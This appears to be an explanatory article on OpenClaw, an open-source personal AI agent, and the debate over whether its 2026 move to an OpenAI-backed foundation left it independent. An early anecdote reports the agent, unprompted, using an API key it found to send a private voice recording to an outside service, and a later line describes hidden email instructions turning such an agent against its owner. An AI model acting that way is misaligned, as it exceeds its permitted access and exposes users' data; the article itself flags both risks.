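# OpenClaw's move to an independent foundation backed by OpenAI

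## OpenClaw and the announcements of February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer. It takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and carries them out using the user's files, accounts and software. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by February it was one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger then announced that he was joining OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 15 February 2026, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's backing.

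People have disagreed ever since about whether OpenAI hired a developer and left the project alone or gained control of OpenClaw without having to buy it. Both announcements are short, and much of the disagreement is about what their wording commits anyone to.

### What OpenClaw does

A chatbot only answers in text, while an agent can also act. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that early users called OpenClaw "AI with hands" because it worked directly on their files.

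Steinberger's favourite illustration comes from a trip to Marrakesh, which he described in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from about 12 February 2026. At the time he had only a prototype, which he had built in an hour. It passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and sent the reply back to WhatsApp. He had then spent a few more hours adding support for images. While walking around the city, he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message asking about a restaurant. He had never built support for audio, but a typing indicator appeared, followed by an answer.

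He asked the agent how it had managed this. The file had arrived without an extension, so the agent had inspected its header and found audio in the Opus format. It had converted the recording with ffmpeg, a common media tool. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, was not on the machine, so the agent had used an OpenAI access key stored there to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. Then it had answered the question about the restaurant.

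The story rests on Steinberger's retelling of the agent's own explanation. Still, there is little reason to doubt it, since a coding agent with command-line access can take every step described. The agent's behavior was also hazardous, because it used a credential it had come across and sent a private recording to an outside company, all without asking.

Users soon gave it larger jobs. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, listed clearing inboxes, making restaurant reservations and checking in for flights. One user had it buy a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted that example but admitted that he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw himself. Security researchers were also cautious, because an agent of this kind can read private data, send messages to the outside world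 and take in text from strangers. Mijares Torres noted that one researcher named this combination the "lethal trifecta". A hostile instruction hidden in an email may be enough to make the agent act against its owner.

Most of the cleverness in Marrakesh came from the model and very little from Steinberger's code. OpenClaw is a harness, the software around a model. It connects the model to chat apps, calls it in a loop, runs the tools it selects and keeps a memory in plain text files. The model comes from elsewhere, and the user picks it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger described setting up OpenClaw for a friend who was not a programmer, using a paid subscription to Anthropic's models. Anthropic later blocked the friend under its subscription rules. The friend then signed up with MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, for $10 a month and kept using the same agent.

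That separation is a large part of why control of OpenClaw matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors all want to supply the model it runs on, and whoever controls the harness has some influence over which model new users try first.

### From WhatsApp relay to OpenClaw

Steinberger did not need the money. He spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a toolkit for displaying PDF files, and left burnt out after it was sold in 2023. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the reported price as €100 million. He told Fridman that he had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025 but assumed that the big laboratories would all build one. By November none had, and he was annoyed enough to build one himself.

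The project's first commit, or saved code change, dates from 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). The project was then a "WhatsApp Relay". In December it became Clawdis, a name combining "claw" and the TARDIS from *Doctor Who*, and in early January it became Clawdbot. A volunteer had meanwhile added support for the chat service Discord. Steinberger put his agent in a public channel there with almost no security and let strangers try to hack it while he worked. He said the surge of interest began on 1 January.

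"Clawd" was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic objected. Clawd was also Anthropic's own name for the Claude Code logo. Steinberger had thought he was safe, saying on another podcast three days before the change, "There's no trademark for this," according to Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*. He later wrote on X that the renaming "Wasn't my decision" and that Anthropic would not let him drop the "d" and call it Clawbot either.

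Accounts differ on how hard Anthropic pushed for the name change. In remarks reported in Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, Steinberger called the company "really nice" and said it had sent someone internal, not lawyers. But his post on OpenClaw's website at the end of January attributes the request to Anthropic's "legal team". The longer account he gave Fridman explains both versions. An employee first sent a friendly email asking for a quick name change, and a second friendly email mentioned that the lawyers were getting uneasy.

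On 27 January the project was renamed Moltbot, after the way lobsters shed their shells. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) reported the change the next day, along with the lobster mascot's new name, Molty. During the switch, Steinberger took about five seconds to move between browser windows. In that time, a cryptocurrency promoter who had been following the project seized the old account name on X, then used it to advertise tokens and spread malware. Steinberger also renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake and lost the old name within half a minute. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he nearly deleted the whole project, but held back because other people had put their time into it.

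Steinberger never liked the name Moltbot, and three days later he replaced it with OpenClaw. This time he planned the change in secret and used decoy names. He had trademark searches done, bought domains, and paid 10K for a business account on X so that he could claim an unused handle. He also called Altman to ask whether OpenAI minded a name beginning with "Open", so the two men were in touch at least two weeks before the February announcements. The call is weak evidence of anything more, since Steinberger said in mid-February that a few weeks earlier he had not been considering a job at a lab.

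Meanwhile, OpenClaw kept growing. In a post at the end of January, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in a single week. By 15 February, Willison counted 196,000 stars, 10,000 commits and 600 contributors. A star is a bookmark added with one click, so it measures attention better than use. The number of contributors is more informative, because each of them had written part of what OpenAI was about to support. Steinberger was still doing most of the core work, running between four and ten coding agents at once, and Fridman put the commits for January alone at 6,600. In the post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger had conceded that the project had outgrown him. He was adding maintainers, who have authority to accept changes into the code, and trying to work out how to pay them, full-time if possible.

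### Running costs and the offers from Meta and OpenAI

Steinberger was not paid for this work, and he told Fridman that he was losing "something between 10 and 20K a month". Roytburg gives a lower figure, up to $10,000 a month in server costs, but she drew on the same interview, and the transcript is the better source. Part of the loss was his own choice, because he passed all sponsorship money on to the smaller open-source projects that OpenClaw depends on, leaving out only Slack, which he thought could manage without the money. By then OpenAI was "helping out a little bit with tokens", meaning free use of its models, and other companies had also been generous.

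He discussed several options on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He could carry on as before. He could also start a company, which many investors wanted to fund, but he had done that already and feared what it would do to the project. If a volunteer submitted an audit log, which records everything the agent has done, a founder would have a reason to keep it out of the free version and sell it, because large businesses pay for such features. Changing the licence to restrict commercial use would be hard with so many contributors, and he disliked the idea anyway. Donations would not raise much, judging by what comparable projects receive.

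That left the large AI laboratories, of which Steinberger found Meta and OpenAI the most interesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted him on WhatsApp and asked for ten minutes to finish some coding. The two then spent another ten minutes arguing about whether Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was better. Zuckerberg used OpenClaw for a week and sent comments, some of them blunt. Steinberger said that he "didn't get the same on the OpenAI side". OpenAI appealed to him because he already used its technology heavily and because it promised him computing speed, which he could not describe in full under a confidentiality agreement.

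His condition for both companies was that the project stay open source. "Maybe it's gonna be a model like Chrome and Chromium," he added. Chromium is the open-source code from which Google builds its browser, Chrome. Anyone can use it to build another browser, but Google leads the work. A project run that way would meet his condition but not be independent in any strong sense. He also said in the same remarks that OpenClaw was too important to hand to one company to "make it theirs", so he had evidently not yet settled on an arrangement.

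The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* (2026) that OpenAI was negotiating to hire Steinberger and "a handful of other people" who helped to maintain OpenClaw, and that Meta was trying to recruit him too. Its reporters, citing two people directly involved, wrote that the OpenAI talks, which began before any public announcement, also covered a foundation to run the existing project. What OpenAI offered Steinberger personally is unknown, and Roytburg's "likely a six-figure-plus offer" is a guess.

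### The terms of the dispute

Open-source code comes with a licence that allows anyone to use, study, change and share it. OpenClaw's MIT licence permits all of this, and selling the code too, as long as people keep the copyright notice. OpenAI and Meta could therefore use OpenClaw without buying anything, and anyone unhappy with its direction could copy the code and start a separate project, called a fork. The licence does not give away the project's name, its domains and accounts, or the authority to decide what goes into the main version. The laboratories were bidding for Steinberger's working hours, which the licence did not cover either.

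A software foundation is an organisation, usually a non-profit, that looks after a project and often holds its name and money. It may answer to a wide membership or to a single sponsor. OpenClaw's foundation is separate from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, though the similar names have caused confusion.

An acquisition is the purchase of a company or its assets. An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to hire a project's people, with or without its assets. Some of the press spoke of an acquisition from the start, but neither Steinberger nor Altman did.

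### Steinberger's announcement

Steinberger published his text on his personal website. Mijares Torres, writing for Bloomberg, dated it to Saturday 14 February, while Shah's Reuters report, *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026), dated it to Sunday 15 February. Altman followed with a post on X on Sunday, and the 15th has become the usual date given for both.

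Steinberger made his main pledge in the summary at the top, where he wrote that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent". Two of these three promises are easy to check, since readers can find out whether a foundation exists and test "open" against the licence. "Independent" is harder to check because Steinberger did not say independent of whom, or in what respect. It could mean that OpenAI would own nothing, that it would have no vote, or only that the project would keep a separate identity. The promise of independence does go further than the condition he had described to Fridman a few days earlier, which concerned only open source.

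Further down, Steinberger's promise is slightly weaker. "To get this into a proper structure I'm working on making it a foundation," he wrote. He was still setting up the foundation himself as he was becoming an OpenAI employee.

Steinberger described OpenAI's role in one sentence. He said the company "already sponsors the project", which fits what he had said about tokens and means that OpenAI's support began before the announcement. He also said it had made "strong commitments to enable me to dedicate my time to it". As worded, this commitment covers only his own time. He mentioned no budget for the foundation and no other staff, and he did not say how much of his week he would spend on OpenClaw. The report of these commitments comes from Steinberger, and Altman's post does not mention them.

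Steinberger wrote in February that the project would stay a place for hackers and for people who want to own their data, "with the goal of supporting even more models and companies". His January post on OpenClaw's website, published before the OpenAI deal, had already listed "support for more models and providers" among the next steps. The release announced in that post added models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo. By restating the goal in February, Steinberger signalled that joining OpenAI would not change the plan.

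Many accounts put this more strongly. Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*, for instance, summarised the news as OpenClaw "remaining open-source and model-agnostic", then quoted Steinberger's actual sentence further down. "Model-agnostic" means able to run on models from different companies without being tied to one. It is a fair description of the software as it then stood, but it is a paraphrase that appears in neither announcement, not a promise that OpenAI or Steinberger made there. It also differs in meaning from what Steinberger wrote, because a project can keep adding models, as he hoped, and still make one company's the default or give it the best-tested integration.

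In the rest of the text, he explains why he was going. He wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which would require access to the newest models and more work on safety. He didn't want to run a large company again, and he thought OpenAI was the fastest way to reach everyone. His reasons suggest that the agent would be an OpenAI product and that OpenClaw would continue alongside it, though they don't commit the project to anything.

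### Altman's announcement

The first of the two paragraphs in Altman's post is about Steinberger, who was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents" and whom Altman called a genius with many ideas about agents that interact with each other. It ends, "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings." The post has not yet mentioned OpenClaw, so "this" most naturally refers to the work on personal agents that Steinberger would do inside OpenAI. The sentence does not state a plan to absorb OpenClaw.

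In the second paragraph, Altman promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" that OpenAI would "continue to support". The promise of support carries more weight than Steinberger's report of OpenAI's commitments because it comes from the company's chief executive, but it is vague. "Support" could mean money, free use of models, paid engineers or goodwill, and "continue" implies only that OpenAI would keep doing whatever it was already doing. Altman closed by saying that supporting open source was important to OpenAI, which added no specific commitment.

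The public promise of independence came from Steinberger, who was leaving to join OpenAI and used the word "independent" in the opening lines of his announcement. OpenAI's chief executive did not use the word in his two-paragraph post. The omission may not mean much in so short a post, and a foundation does imply some distance from its sponsor.

Altered versions of Altman's post are in circulation. The full post appears in identical copies in the blog entry *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026) and in a forum thread, *OpenAI hires the "I ship code I don't read" guy*, and the key sentence in the Reuters and Bloomberg reports matches both. *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* (2026), by the OpenClaws.io Team, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI will "contribute to and help fund" the project, which changes an open-ended offer of support into a promise of money. Another web page,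 *Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI, OpenClaw Transitions to Foundation*, attributes to him a short speech about how "OpenClaw isn't just a tool", in which only the description of Steinberger as a genius comes from the post. The same page wrongly describes Steinberger as a cryptographer with a long career at Apple.

### What neither text gave

Steinberger wrote that OpenAI sponsored the project, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would continue to support it, but neither gave an amount. The support could have been a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month or several salaries.

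They also did not name a board or say who would choose one. *Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI, OpenClaw Transitions to Foundation* describes a proposed board of seven to nine members and a commitment to the Apache 2.0 licence. Neither announcement contains these plans, and OpenClaw used the MIT licence, so the page does not show what the two men had agreed.

The announcements also contain nothing about assets. The phrases "move to" and "live in" do not specify a transfer of ownership, so they leave open who would hold the name, the domains and the GitHub account, and whether anyone would sign these over at all. Willison wrote in an update that day that Steinberger planned to "transfer ownership of OpenClaw to a new independent foundation", and many readers probably understood the announcements the same way. With 600 contributors, it was not obvious that the code was Steinberger's to transfer.

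And there was no date. The OpenClaw Foundation launched publicly on 8 July 2026, nearly five months later.

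## The case that OpenClaw stayed independent

When the foundation launched in July 2026, Steinberger wrote on X, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." He added that the foundation was independent, "with sponsors rather than owners". Dave Morin, the founder of the investment firm Offline Ventures and the first outsider on the board, said the foundation would keep OpenClaw independent "regardless of where Peter works".

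Those remarks contain most of the case, which rests on four points. OpenAI hired a person, which did not transfer the project to it. The project's new home is a charity, which has no shares for OpenAI to buy. The licence lets anyone who dislikes the project's direction copy the code and develop it separately. Many other companies, including some of OpenAI's rivals, also help to build OpenClaw.

### The "Switzerland of AI"

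Morin gave a long defence of the arrangement in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), an interview recorded on 2 March. The host, Jason Calacanis, opened by saying that OpenClaw "was acquihired" and that Altman "bought it, sort of". Morin did not challenge this description and talked about how the foundation began. He had written to Steinberger in early January to thank him for the software, and soon urged him to look into a foundation "no matter what you decide". If Morin remembers correctly, the idea came before OpenAI's offer, which counts against any suspicion that OpenAI invented the foundation as cover.

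Morin wanted as many of the big laboratories as possible to take part, to make the foundation "the Switzerland of AI". The comparison came from his experience as a user. Someone running OpenClaw on a Mac can use any company's models, and he thought the foundation should be equally open to the companies. Steinberger soon took up the comparison, insisting in his first interview after starting at OpenAI that OpenClaw would be "little Switzerland" (Heath, 2026, *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next*).

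The foundation was official by July. In the launch statement on OpenClaw's website, signed "Dave & Peter", the two men described their ambition as "neutral ground where every model and every lab can plug into the technology". They compared the foundation to the organisations behind Linux, Apache and Mozilla, and wrote that it had already convened councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment.

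This kind of neutrality is a higher standard than having no owner, because a project that nobody owns can still favour one laboratory. Morin and Steinberger presented it as a goal, so it is fairer to judge them on their progress towards it than to read the phrase as describing OpenClaw in July.

### Why Steinberger did not found a company

Steinberger chose not to turn OpenClaw into a start-up, whose shares OpenAI could have bought. In his February post, he agreed that OpenClaw could become "a huge company" but wrote that the prospect was "not really exciting for me" and called himself "a builder at heart".

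Roytburg (2026) reports in Fortune that board meetings, conflicts among founders and constant demands from customers had worn Steinberger down at PSPDFKit. By the end, Steinberger told Fridman, "I couldn't get code out anymore." He gave a similar explanation at OpenAI's offices in March, when he told Heath that he hadn't planned to work at any company and did this "because it's fun". He did not say why he had picked OpenAI over Meta.

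On This Week in Startups, Calacanis said that he and Morin, both investors, were "very disappointed" that OpenClaw had not become a for-profit business, and that he was sure they had both lobbied for one. Morin didn't object. He is a somewhat more credible advocate for the foundation because he might have made more money from a company he could invest in. But he told Calacanis that the opportunity for investors now lay in businesses built around OpenClaw, so he still has an interest in the project's stability.

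Steinberger's reasons are good evidence that he did not set out to sell OpenClaw, but they don't show who controls it now. He also still has management work at the foundation. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), the organiser's summary of his April talk at a conference in Europe, reports that he compared the foundation to a company whose leaders lack the usual authority because volunteers do most of the work.

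### OpenAI hired a person

Steinberger's statement on X is sound as a claim about property. Taking a job does not give a programmer's new employer ownership of a project that hundreds of other people helped write. OpenAI would have needed a separate agreement to get OpenClaw's name or accounts.

Steinberger reportedly said much the same in February. TechBullion's *Building the future with OpenAI* quotes him answering "No, and this is important" when asked whether OpenClaw would become an OpenAI product. The interview is weak evidence because TechBullion is a minor outlet and one of the answers closely follows Altman's post, even repeating the phrase "the next generation of personal agents". But the denial is consistent with what Steinberger has said elsewhere.

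When the co-host of This Week in Startups asked how much authority Steinberger still had, Morin replied that it was "Peter's project" and that Steinberger would make the decisions, especially the technical ones. Morin also said the foundation "exists to protect it, not to control it". The July launch statement on OpenClaw's website also says "Peter keeps making the calls". It describes Claw Labs, a team Steinberger leads inside OpenAI that works on product improvements shared with OpenClaw.

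Steinberger's role complicates the case for independence. The foundation is supposed to protect OpenClaw from any one company, yet it defers on technical questions to him, and he works for OpenAI, the company people worry about most. If OpenAI wanted a feature that was bad for other laboratories, he would be deciding on a request from his own employer.

Morin's phrase "regardless of where Peter works" suggests that Steinberger, who ran OpenClaw before OpenAI hired him, would go on running it if he left. OpenAI pays for his time, but if Morin is right, it could not keep the project by dismissing him. An ordinary purchase would have removed that protection. However, the protection matters most if he leaves and does much less while OpenAI employs him.

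### A charity has no shares

The foundation is a 501(c)(3), a type of US charity that has no owners and may not distribute profits. However much OpenAI gives, it cannot buy a majority stake or receive dividends. The phrase "sponsors rather than owners" is therefore accurate for the foundation, and unlike most of the case for independence, this point does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

But the foundation's lack of shareholders doesn't protect the OpenClaw name or GitHub account if someone else owns them. The people who choose the charity's board can also steer it without owning any of it. Large donors may have influence too, and OpenAI is one, although the University of Michigan has given more.

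For several months the charitable foundation could not have done much to protect OpenClaw's independence. On 2 March, Morin said that he and his colleagues were still "deep in the middle" of working out its governance and that it could not yet accept donations, though he hoped it could within a couple of weeks. In an April talk, according to AI Engineer, Steinberger described the foundation as nearly complete but held up by the banks. *OpenClaw Foundation*, an unsigned page of notes on the same talk, says the structure guarantees against capture by any single company. That overstates what the foundation could do before it was fully operating. Until then, users had to rely mainly on the licence and on what Steinberger and Altman had said.

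According to the same notes, one purpose of the foundation was to prevent the story that OpenAI had "bought OpenClaw". A foundation set up partly to improve appearances can still keep a project independent, but its existence alone doesn't show that it does.

### Anyone can leave with the code

Morin had helped build Facebook's platform for outside developers, and on This Week in Startups he said he had seen what could go wrong with such platforms. Calacanis said that Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft had all courted developers, and that large platforms tend eventually to take the best opportunities for themselves. Morin wanted people to be able to build on OpenClaw and trust that "it's not going to be ripped out from under you".

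The MIT licence does much to protect OpenClaw's independence. Whatever OpenAI or the foundation does later, people can go on using and changing the code already released under it, which limits the harm OpenAI could do to them. Developers who depended on access to Facebook's platform had no such fallback.

However, the licence would give them the same right if OpenAI had bought the whole project, so it isn't evidence against an acquisition. It is still a good reason to worry less about one.

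Maintaining a fork would also take a lot of work. In March, Morin said that more than 5,000 proposed changes were awaiting review at any time. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reported that the 30 August release alone contained over 16,000 such changes, and that the project had shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before it. Security reports add to the work. Steinberger said in April that he had received 1,142 security advisories, about 16.6 a day, and that 99 of the total were marked critical. Many appeared to be written by AI agents, but AI Engineer notes that maintainers still had to inspect them carefully.

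A few unhappy volunteers could copy OpenClaw in minutes but might struggle to keep the copy safe. A large company with its own engineers could manage better, so the credibility of a threat to fork depends on which organisations might back it.

### Other companies help to build it

By AI Engineer's account, Steinberger deliberately spread maintainers and collaborators across companies because he wanted more people to share the work of landing changes and did not want OpenAI to appear to control the project. Video Highlight's *State of the Claw*, another summary of the talk, mentions work with Nvidia and Red Hat and contact with the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance. The notes in *OpenClaw Foundation* add Microsoft, Salesforce, Slack and Telegram, and record that OpenAI limits its own contributions so that the project doesn't appear to be under its control. None of these three sources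 is a transcript, so their exact wording should not carry much weight.

The launch statement is better evidence for the main point. In it, Morin and Steinberger wrote that Tencent had added full-time maintainers and that Red Hat had a dedicated OpenClaw team, including a core maintainer. Microsoft had built a product called Scout on OpenClaw and was contributing changes back. Red Hat has since increased its commitment, which Watt (2026) announced on 9 September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

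The maintainers matter more to OpenClaw's independence than the number of contributors. Rudolph counted 933 people who worked on the August release, 569 of them for the first time. The project clearly takes code from strangers, but first-time contributors have no say over what goes in. Maintainers can accept changes, so those at Tencent and Red Hat share the day-to-day authority. They are also well placed to notice if someone starts changing the code to favor OpenAI.

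It is less clear how many of these companies are OpenAI's rivals. Tencent and ByteDance develop competing models, but Red Hat mainly sells enterprise software, and Nvidia and Microsoft have both invested in OpenAI. The partners named at the launch do not include Anthropic, Google or Meta, even though Morin and Steinberger wrote that the foundation worked with more than 30 organisations "across every major AI lab, cloud, and platform". In March, the co-host of This Week in Startups had asked Morin whether Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google's Gemini team would become sponsors. "Let's hope so," he replied, adding that he was in talks with everyone.

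Nor does outside help amount to outside control, as Google's leadership of Chromium shows.

### What OpenAI's staff have promised

Much of the remaining case depends on OpenAI's intentions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both offered public reassurance in February. Brockman welcomed Steinberger with a note about commitment to open source and helping OpenClaw flourish, according to a paraphrase by the blog VibecodedThis.

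Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* reported that, despite these assurances, some people on Reddit were calling the project "ClosedClaw" and asking whether support from OpenAI was the same as independence from it. Kilo's blogger thought the questions were reasonable but urged readers to stay calm and consider the size of the community.

The "closed claw" worry came up again in April, when Steinberger took questions after his talk. In Video Highlight's paraphrase, he acknowledged past criticism of OpenAI's record on open source but said it had improved, citing the open-source release of Codex. He also described growing enthusiasm for open source inside the company and said other leading laboratories were more protective of their code. By then he was an OpenAI employee, so he knew more about its plans than outsiders did but also had an obvious reason to speak well of it. The Codex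 example supports only part of his case, because publishing the code of an agent OpenAI runs is different from letting others run one.

The firmest assurance came with the July launch, when Morin and Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's website that Steinberger had continued to run OpenClaw as "an open and independent project" since joining OpenAI, and that OpenAI "has made a commitment to keep it that way". That goes further than Altman's February post, which did not use the word "independent". But the foundation published this promise on OpenAI's behalf, in a post signed by Steinberger, an OpenAI employee. The post gave no terms for the commitment, such as how long it would last or what the foundation could do if OpenAI broke it.

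## The case that OpenAI acquired or controls OpenClaw

Some people who say that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw mean that OpenAI paid for the project and now owns it. Others mean that OpenAI got most of what a buyer would want without buying anything. Press reports spread the first claim in the days after 15 February 2026 but offered very little evidence for it. The claim that OpenAI gained control by other means is harder to dismiss.

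### How the press described the deal

The news agencies reported that OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger. Shah wrote for Reuters that he was joining the company, and Mijares Torres wrote for Bloomberg that he would help bolster its products. AFP's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent tool's creator* (2026) reported the hire in its first line. In The Verge, O'Brien's *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger is joining OpenAI* (2026) added below the headline that OpenClaw would live on as an open-source project. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI "just hired a guy named Peter Steinberger".

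VentureBeat, a technology news site, put "OpenAI's acquisition of OpenClaw" in its headline and used the word "acquisition" throughout the article. But nothing in the article describes OpenAI buying anything, and its second paragraph reported that the project would move to an independent foundation. Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* reported that Altman had announced that OpenAI "has absorbed OpenClaw by hiring" Steinberger. Altman had announced the hire and the foundation, but the word "absorbed" was Engadget's.

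The gadget site Geeky Gadgets made the strongest claim, stating outright in its opening that OpenAI "has acquired OpenClaw". The article is a poor source because it retells a video by the commentator Sam Witteveen and misspells both of the project's earlier names, as "Claudebot" and "Maltbot". The only transaction it describes is Steinberger's move to OpenAI.

Press descriptions of OpenAI's role still varied months later. On 23 February, Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, that the software "is now in the hands of OpenAI", although Bloomberg's own news report had described a hire. In late June, Hall (2026), in *OpenClaw just launched an official app for iPhone, details here*, wrote only that OpenClaw had "gained OpenAI's support".

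The reporters with the best access generally described a hire. The Information, whose reporters had spoken to two people directly involved, described talks about recruiting Steinberger and others. In his 18 February newsletter, Heath (2026) wrote that Steinberger had been weighing "two job offers". Willison (2026) expected ownership to pass to the foundation.

### Why a hire became an acquisition

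The simplest explanation for the claim that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw is that people shortened "acqui-hire" to "acquire". Leanware's *OpenAI Acquires OpenClaw* (2026), a software firm's blog post, uses "acquires" in its title but "acqui-hire" in its text, where Steinberger "ultimately joined OpenAI through an acqui-hire". Even "acqui-hire" is a loose description, since an acqui-hire usually involves a company and Steinberger had decided not to found one.

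VentureBeat further blurred the distinction between hiring OpenClaw's founder and acquiring the project by listing OpenClaw alongside Meta's purchases of Manus AI and Limitless AI as signs that the market for agents was consolidating. Other writers then also began to describe an acquisition. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, a sceptical post on his technology blog, Battelle (2026) wrote that OpenAI "appeared to acquire OpenClaw" and linked those words to VentureBeat's article. He added, "Technically, its founder joined, but the narrative is clear."

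Talk of takeover offers had also led readers to expect a sale. The published transcript of Steinberger's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded a few days before the announcement, has a chapter headed "Acquisition offers from OpenAI and Meta", but in it Fridman asked which companies Steinberger was considering working with. Steinberger answered mostly as someone choosing a job would. He had never worked at a large company and was curious whether he would like it. His remark that it would be gratifying to "put a price on all the work I did for free" is more ambiguous, but he also called OpenClaw too important to give to a company, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary sale. After he chose OpenAI, Parekh's newsletter issue *AI* still carried the subtitle "OpenAI beats Meta to acquire OpenClaw".

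The Information's report may have added to the impression because it also covered other maintainers and said "Steinberger and his team" were expected to work on personal agents at OpenAI. A company that hires a founder and his colleagues gets most of what makes up a small software business. However, the article described unfinished talks, and the update added after the announcements confirmed only that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and that there would be a foundation.

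Some readers confused OpenClaw's foundation with the OpenAI Foundation. The Indian financial firm Motilal Oswal told its customers on 16 February that OpenClaw would become a project "within OpenAI's foundation". Its headline, *Steinberger joins OpenAI after OpenClaw's open-source bot foundation* (2026), looks like a garbled version of the Reuters headline, so the mistake probably came from condensing the news. It is still a serious mistake, because a project inside the OpenAI Foundation would belong to the same group as ChatGPT.

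Much of the coverage made it look as though OpenAI was setting up OpenClaw's foundation. Reuters attributed the news that the bot "is becoming a foundation" to Altman, but Steinberger had written that he was working on it himself, and Morin remembers suggesting the idea in January. Still, the impression has some basis. The Information reported that the foundation came up in the same talks as the jobs, so OpenAI had a chance to influence its design before it existed. Nobody has published what the company asked for, if anything.

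### The billion-dollar prices

Engadget reported that OpenAI and Meta had both made offers in the "billions", crediting the claim to a website called Implicator.AI but giving no document or named source. It said OpenClaw's popularity attracted the companies more than its code did. The newsletter AI Agents Gone Wild then wrote that OpenAI had hired the founder and "acquired the company, reportedly in a multibillion-dollar deal". The newsletter presented a rumoured offer as a completed purchase, although Steinberger had chosen not to start a company.

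The number may have come from a misunderstanding of the Fridman interview. When Steinberger said he could start a company, Fridman replied that he would probably raise a lot of money: "I don't know, hundreds of millions, billions. I don't know." Fridman was guessing what investors might put into a hypothetical start-up. Steinberger did not address the figure and said only that the idea did not excite him much.

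The number he later said he could not reveal was about computing speed. He told listeners to think of "the Cerebras deal", a reference to a maker of fast AI chips. A careless listener could combine the two passages into a secret offer worth billions. There is no proof that anyone did, and the interview contains no purchase price.

The claim of a price in the billions is best treated as a rumour, because better-informed accounts don't support it. The Information had sources in the negotiations and reported no price. Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*, noted that "no financial terms were disclosed".

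Steinberger may still have been offered a lot of money. He told Fridman that he had informed both companies he was not doing it for the money, but he could still have accepted a large package. Battelle wrote that Steinberger is "now a millionaire", but he must already have been one if the reported price for PSPDFKit is roughly right. A salary or share grant would pay for his work at OpenAI. It would be a price for OpenClaw only if the contract also covered the project's assets, and no report shows that it did.

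### Control without a purchase

The lack of a purchase is weaker evidence of OpenClaw's independence from OpenAI than it first appears. The code was already free to use, and by hiring Steinberger, OpenAI put the person who makes the project's technical decisions on its payroll. Some of the project's following came with him. Buying OpenClaw outright would have added the name, the domains, the accounts and a formal right to give orders. Those things matter, but they are a small part of what made OpenClaw attractive.

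OpenAI has also put money into the project and has a commercial interest in it. In the post quoted in *OpenAI hires the "I ship code I don't read" guy*, Altman said he expected Steinberger's work to become "core to our product offerings". Even if he meant only products built inside OpenAI, a company that expects personal agents to be central to its business has good reason to care which models work best with the most popular open-source agent.

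OpenAI may even be better off not owning OpenClaw. Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, told VentureBeat that his company had forbidden employees to install OpenClaw on company laptops because of the security risks. He thought the software had succeeded partly because it was "unhinged", and said of OpenAI, "They can't release anything like that." He also doubted that acquiring the project would bring OpenAI much closer to the safe version that businesses want. He pointed out that Anthropic already had a more locked-down product with a similar aim, Claude Cowork.

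If Chase was right, ownership would have made OpenAI answerable for software that it would never have released itself. Olson was already treating OpenClaw's security as Altman's problem in her column within about a week of the announcement. With a separate foundation, OpenAI can employ the project's leader and learn from its users while the foundation answers for the risks. A sceptic would call this control without responsibility. But the risks also give OpenAI a reason to let the foundation make its own decisions.

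OpenAI could also harm the project, even without a vote on any board, by drawing Steinberger's attention away from it. He told Fridman that OpenClaw was "not gonna be the thing that I'm gonna work" on until he was 80. He said some of his other ideas would be much better suited to a place where he had access to "the latest toys". If OpenAI kept him busy with its own products, his best ideas might go into them, and OpenClaw might get only maintenance. The project's frequent releases through August suggest this had not happened by then.

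The argument for control is weakest where it depends on Steinberger obeying OpenAI. He is rich enough to resign, and he told Fridman that if the job did not work out, "I can just do my own thing again." He had also predicted that people would say he had sold out, so he knew his reputation was at stake. He can therefore refuse an instruction to damage his own project. But he wrote in his February post that he and the people at OpenAI "share the same vision", and a leader who agrees with his employer will often make the choices it wants without being told to. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such agreement apart from control.

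### What sceptics asked in February and March

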